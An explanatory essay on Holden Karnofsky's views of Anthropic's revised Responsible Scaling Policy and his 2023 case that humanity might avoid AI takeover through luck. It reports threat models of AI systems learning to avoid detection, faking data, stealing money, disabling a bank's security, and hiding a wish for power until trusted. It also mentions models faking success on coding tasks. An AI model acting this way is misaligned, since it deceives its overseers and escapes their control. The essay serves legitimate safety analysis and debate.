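### Why Anthropic gave up its hard commitments

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the danger thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic promised to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels. Many readers took the policy as a promise to pause if Anthropic could not do so.

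Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that implied promise. Anthropic (2026) separated the safeguards it would pursue whatever its rivals did from a more demanding set that it recommended for the whole industry. It also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Karnofsky led the revision and defended it in a personal post the same day.

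Karnofsky argued that the old approach had expected too much of tests for dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expected companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone". A company that paused there to raise the alarm would probably look deluded, while its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

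Karnofsky also thought some requirements were out of reach. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once models became capable enough, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide such protection in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it just as drastically. This put pressure on staff to conclude that models had not reached the threshold. He had felt this pressure himself, but he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

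By contrast, he thought the policy had worked well when it set a difficult but achievable goal. Anthropic had made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons, which required many departments with other priorities to cooperate. He compared the new roadmap to running a race for a personal record instead of a world record.

Karnofsky also rejected, as he had in a 2025 interview with Wiblin, the idea that AI companies were in a prisoner's dilemma in which all would like to slow down but none dared to go first. He thought some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He still thought a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but doubted that anyone could specify them well enough in advance to make a good commitment.

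Karnofsky attributed the revision to flaws in the old policy, not to a mistake in the nearcast. The revision looks less like a reversal when compared with the 2022 posts than with the 2023 commitments. The nearcast assumed that Magma had a lead and that IAIA was capable, whereas Karnofsky now described a company with close rivals and too little regulation to restrain those rivals. He had already favored flexibility in the nearcast, where he imagined IAIA without fixed if-then rules. He had also expected in 2022 that a company in the lead would find it easier to make deals, and in 2026 he argued that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw.

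Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, makes some promises depend on competitors. These promises concern models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay as needed to match their standards. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" pausing but does not promise to. Under this policy, a company in Magma's position with such a model would have to delay if it clearly had a 12-month lead, but probably not if it had a one-month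 lead.

### The dispute over broken promises

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), agreed that Anthropic should admit it would not keep its commitments, but argued that it had still broken promises people had relied on. He cited Oliver Habryka, who said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz thought this impression had helped Anthropic, including in recruiting people worried about AI risk. He expected competition to become an excuse for releasing almost anything, and doubted that the embarrassment of missing a public goal could replace the threat of having to stop.

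Karnofsky acknowledged that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding. Habryka and Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said that Karnofsky himself had been consistent about how firm the commitments were. But the policy's history gives the critics some support. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", and the broader exception came later.

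Karnofsky may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but that does not address the complaint about trust. The deals between companies in his 2022 plan would work only if each company trusted the others' promises, and Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had made such coordination harder.

Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI but wrote in a personal capacity, reacted negatively at first and then became more favourable. They feared that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their policies without adding anything in return. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also noted that Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards, and they valued the new reports for covering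 models used only inside the company.

They thought Anthropic's argument about competition should lead it to push harder for regulation. They also objected that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a report covers a model above the research-automation threshold and the report's public version omits important information. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request one. Anthropic calls these reviews an experiment because no well-established organisations do this work. In Karnofsky's scenario, IAIA would have done most of it.

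## Karnofsky's later case that luck could be enough

The deployment plan depends on a careful company with a lead and a competent monitoring body. In 2023, Karnofsky asked how things might go without them. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a story he published on Cold Takes that January, describes how they could go badly. Companies first use AI for jobs such as customer service, and when the systems give false information or insult people, developers train the behaviour away. Later systems do much of the world's research, and some of them fake data or steal money to get better results. Developers try to train this away too and see fewer incidents, but the systems have mostly learned not to get caught. When someone at a leading company warns about this, a colleague points to a chart of falling incidents and says competitors won't wait. Much clearer signs eventually appear, such as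 a theft in which a bank's own AI systems switch off its security. By then AI runs too much of the economy for anyone to stop it, and humans lose control for good.

Karnofsky called this his default picture of what would happen if people paid little attention to the risk, though he thought the details very unlikely to be right. But he didn't think carelessness made such an ending certain, and he explained why in *Success without dignity*, posted on LessWrong on 14 March 2023.

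### A modest claim

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky explained that his title was a play on "death with dignity", a phrase from the longtime AI alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had argued in 2022 that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and should at least die fighting well. He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so doubling the odds always earns the same amount of dignity. But doubling the odds raises a 0.1% chance of survival only to about 0.2%, while it raises a 50% chance to 67%. Yudkowsky thought humanity's chance was near zero, where even very good work barely changes it, while Karnofsky thought it was somewhere in the middle, where extra effort makes the most difference.

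Karnofsky claimed only that humanity had a "nontrivial" chance (more than 10%, according to a footnote) of avoiding AI takeover in a future of minimal dignity. Minimal dignity means that the field working on takeover risk barely grows in size or influence and makes no very surprising discoveries. The claim doesn't cover other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

Karnofsky thought the burden of proof was on anyone who denied this, because takeover is a fairly specific event and his conditions leave most of the future open. One reader of his post agreed about the burden but doubted that luck was a strong default. The reader argued that inventors have rarely foreseen the long-term effects of their technologies and that humanity has never had much control over technological progress, so a good future would require a radical improvement. This is a good reason to doubt that everything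 will turn out well, but Karnofsky claimed only that takeover might not happen. The reader also conceded that general arguments like these matter much less than the technical facts.

### Why the first powerful systems might be safe

The argument starts with human-level-ish AI, Karnofsky's term for AI roughly as capable as people rather than far more capable. He thought such systems might be extremely hard to align, but also found it plausible that aligning them would be easy or take no special effort.

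Much depends on how accurately developers reward their systems. AI companies have commercial reasons to work on this, so accuracy might improve even if nobody in charge is thinking about takeover.

The system must also learn the right lesson from its rewards. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing probably has a concept of doing what its supervisor is hoping for, and it also has a concept of fooling the supervisor. But if people do even basic audits, a system no smarter than they are may find it hard to fool them consistently. Deception would then be a losing strategy in training, and a little more training might be enough to make the system do what people intend.

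Karnofsky also distinguished between supervising each step of a task and judging only the result. If a company has an AI run a business for months and rewards it based on profit, it may also be rewarding the AI for lying to customers or hiding losses. If people approve every step, the AI can still learn to do what merely looks good to them, but it has less reason to pursue a result by any means available. Training on the results of long tasks was still unwieldy in 2023, and the most capable models had received little of it.

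Finally, nobody knew whether a capable AI would naturally form ambitious goals. Karnofsky thought current methods were not clearly set up to produce systems that try to maximize any one thing. He also thought some countermeasures from his 2022 list might work well on human-level-ish systems without a breakthrough. For example, such a system might be unable to disguise its internal states, so developers could use those states in training.

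### How safe systems might contain unsafe ones

Even if the first human-level-ish systems are safe, someone may use them to build more capable systems that are unsafe. Powerful AI may also become cheap enough for careless or malicious people to build their own. Karnofsky's main hope is that if aligning systems at this level takes few resources, aligned systems may greatly outnumber misaligned ones. Developers can then use the aligned systems to work on alignment, monitoring and measuring the danger.

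Developers can also use them to make AI more capable, which increases the danger. But Karnofsky pointed out that safety research would not have to keep pace forever, because one large success might be enough. Researchers might find a cheap alignment method that works at any level of capability, or a demonstration of danger that convinces governments to enforce strict standards. AI might also become good enough at patching security holes for people to contain even extremely capable systems. After that, people and aligned AI could use their greater numbers to suppress misaligned AI, increasing their advantage further.

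### Three objections

Karnofsky listed the arguments he had most often heard for thinking this hopeless. One is that AI may surpass its supervisors so quickly that there is no useful period of human-level-ish AI. He expected very fast progress by historical standards, perhaps with only months between human-level-ish AI and something far more capable. But large numbers of AI researchers could do a lot of work in a few months. He thought much depended on whether AI research mainly increased the number of AI systems or the ability of each one. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, posted that June, he repeated that an increase in each system's ability was the more dangerous possibility and seemed more likely to him.

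Another objection is that an AI can't become capable enough to be useful without also acquiring dangerous goals. Karnofsky had discussed this in late 2022 with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he described their disagreement in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. They imagined a model with about a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. After it learns to predict text, developers use about ten rounds of reinforcement to make it act exactly like a particular alignment researcher, Alice. Karnofsky chose this example because it seemed unusually safe. The real Alice would not do anything monstrous, so a faithful copy wouldn't either.

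Soares thought the copy would probably be dangerous anyway. To do original research, it would have to learn habits such as removing obstacles, gaining options and reconsidering its goals. Human writing is full of these habits, and they work in almost any situation. He thought Alice's reluctance to do terrible things would be much harder to learn. Alice doesn't murder people for their money, but someone who secretly wanted to conquer the world usually wouldn't either, because it would be a bad strategy. A model could therefore predict Alice's behaviour in ordinary situations while being wrong about her motives. When its research took it far beyond those situations, it would keep the useful habits but might lose the restraint.

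Karnofsky replied that avoiding obviously terrible acts is a much lower standard than having good values, and that a realistic amount of training might achieve it. He also thought an AI could do excellent alignment research while being rather stupid in other ways and without reconsidering its own goals. He reported that Soares was about 85% confident in the argument, and said he could imagine reaching perhaps 70% himself after much more thought. If a method this simple had at least a 20% chance of producing safe and powerful AI, he would take seriously the possibility that luck could be enough. If the chance were 10% or less, he thought humanity would need a major advance.

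A later reviewer of the discussion thought neither side had a decisive case, but found it awkward that some of Karnofsky's hope depends on the copy being less reflective than a real researcher. The copy would have to be good enough to be useful without being so good that it became dangerous, and the reviewer doubted that anything met both conditions.

The remaining objection is that attack may be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems could cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones greatly outnumbered them. Karnofsky saw little evidence of this in history. Some people are willing to cause mass destruction even at great harm to themselves, but they haven't brought down civilisation. He also thought misaligned AI would be less likely to attack if it expected to lose in the end. History is limited evidence, since none of those people had the abilities of an advanced AI.

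### What the odds add up to

Karnofsky gave each objection less than a 50% chance of being right. Suppose the three objections are independent, each has a 49% chance of being right, and any one being right would lead to a takeover. The chance that all three are wrong is then 0.51³, or about 13%. This fits his claim of more than 10%, but it leaves about an 87% chance of takeover. For success to be at least 50% likely under the same assumptions, each objection could have at most about a 21% chance of being right.

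The objections probably aren't independent. For example, if AI quickly becomes far more capable than people, it is also more likely to find an attack that people can't stop. This overlap raises the chance of success because it concentrates the failures in fewer possible futures. If the objections were always right or wrong together, all three would be wrong 51% of the time. But if they tended to be right in different futures, the chance of success could fall below 13%, and in the extreme case to zero.

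Other routes to takeover would also lower the 13% figure. One more independent route with a 25% chance would bring it down to just under 10%. Soares told Karnofsky that his own pessimism rested on "doom being disjunctive", meaning that there are many separate ways to fail, rather than on their particular dispute. On the other hand, an objection can be right without ruling out success. For instance, AI might outgrow its supervisors within months and still do enough safety research in that time. Karnofsky's estimates therefore support his modest claim, but they can't show that success is likely.

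### The growth of reinforcement learning

One of his reasons for hope depended on how companies trained AI in early 2023. The most capable models had undergone a lot of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and very little reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. Garfinkel (2023), in *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI*, put pretraining at 90–99% of the computing power used for a large language model and the later feedback stage at 1–10%. Karnofsky liked this combination because pretraining supplies human-like concepts, while a small amount of reinforcement offers few chances to reward deception. He guessed that the situation would get worse.

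Reinforcement learning has since become much more important. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2025, described large gains from it, although AI companies still generally spent much less on it than on pretraining. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* later reported that OpenAI had used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so for 18 months OpenAI's improvements came from what it did after pretraining.

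According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding company Cursor disclosed that it used more computing power on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model. One disclosure is weak evidence for the claim by Digital Applied, which sells AI services, that this is now normal at leading companies. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the data on scaling up reinforcement learning as thin. Karnofsky was right about the direction of change, and the favourable starting point he described in 2023 no longer exists. How much this increases the danger depends on what developers reward.

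### From a plan to a playbook

Karnofsky was arguing against the view that only a miracle can save humanity, which implies that little matters except gaining time and supporting a few brilliant researchers. He thought many ordinary things could help, including clear communication and a good reputation with regulators, and he did not want anyone to relax because luck might be enough. He expected society's handling of AI to look like a "dumpster fire" up close, but thought the same was true of most successful human efforts, including the eradication of smallpox.

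He therefore preferred the word "playbook" to "plan," which suggests that people will fail unless they complete several particular steps. The *Playbook* describes four kinds of work, chosen so that most would help a little if they went fairly well and a lot if they went very well, even if people neglected the others.

A small success in alignment research might be one convincing example of an AI that seemed to have become well behaved but was secretly looking for chances to misbehave. A large one would be a cheap alignment method that works even on systems far more capable than people. Standards and monitoring could begin with a loose, voluntary rule that companies must not release an AI able to spread on its own without strong evidence of security and alignment. Companies that refused might find it harder to recruit. Governments might later copy the rule, and the United States might impose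 it on other countries through sanctions or even cyberattacks.

A successful and careful AI company could pay for safety research and develop practices that others copy. With a lead of several months, it could use its first human-level-ish systems to do a huge amount of this research. Karnofsky considered this the riskiest of the four, because an AI company can do almost unlimited harm and outsiders have no foolproof way to judge its leaders. He disclosed that his wife owned significant equity in Anthropic and OpenAI. Finally, he thought a handful of very good security specialists could make it much harder for a state to steal a powerful model. He admitted that this work fit his scheme less well, since even excellent security would probably not be enough if everything else went badly.

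### Less dignity and more hope

In July 2025, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he still felt good about *Success without dignity* and repeated its central idea that humanity could handle AI terribly and still get a good outcome. He compared this to COVID-19, when vaccines arrived quickly even though he thought much of the policy response was senseless or harmful. He also kept the two steps of the argument. He said a few months with human-level-ish AI might produce thousands or even millions of person-years of safety work.

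Karnofsky had become more pessimistic about how society was responding to AI. In 2023, prominent scientists and the heads of leading AI companies had signed a statement about the risk of extinction, and the UK had held an international summit. Since then, he had seen even moderate proposals for regulation meet intense hostility and companies behave recklessly without much apparent consequence. He said humanity's handling of AI was probably close to 0 on a scale of 0 to 10.

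Karnofsky had become more hopeful about the technology. Some earlier writers had expected AI to go almost immediately from the level of an unintelligent person to that of Einstein and beyond. Karnofsky thought AI had reached the lower level by about GPT-4 in 2023, so researchers had had more than two years to study systems that were capable enough to be informative but not to take over.

Reinforcement learning also worried Karnofsky less in practice than it had in advance. He had expected companies to give AI very open-ended tasks, such as making money by any means over a long period, and to reward it according to the result. He compared this to natural selection, which in effect gave humans 80 years to reproduce however they could and made them fairly hungry for power. Instead, companies were mostly training AI on short tasks with checkable results, especially in programming. An AI trained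 this way may learn to cheat, but it gets little practice at accumulating power. Karnofsky thought companies might build AI that could automate AI research before they needed more open-ended training, though he was not confident of this.

Karnofsky distinguished between an AI that is merely misaligned and one that also seeks power. He said the models of mid-2025 were clearly misaligned in some ways, since they faked success on programming tasks, but he saw few signs that they wanted money or influence for themselves. That observation is limited evidence about later models, and Anthropic's decision in 2026 to raise its rating of misalignment risk is a reason for caution. Karnofsky himself pointed out that an AI that wanted power might do best to behave perfectly and wait for people to give it more responsibility, in which case the absence of bad behaviour would be very weak evidence that it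 did not want power.

Wiblin, the interviewer, asked him whether one reckless company could undo everyone else's work. Karnofsky answered that the side with most of the resources usually wins, just as the police generally keep order even though criminals ignore the rules. His answer assumes that the reckless companies are behind, and he agreed there would be a problem if they were not. Wiblin also suggested that biological weapons might favour the attacker, and that military competition might push countries to give AI control of weapons too early. Karnofsky accepted that things could go wrong in these ways but did not think they probably would.

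The 80,000 Hours summary gives his odds of things going well as roughly 50/50 even if humanity remains reckless. In the conversation itself he was slightly more optimistic and said a happy ending was probable, though he called this a subjective guess. These odds aren't directly comparable to his 2023 figure of "more than 10%", which was a minimum and referred only to avoiding takeover in a future where the safety field barely grew. He also told listeners not to simply trust him, given his family's financial stake in Anthropic.
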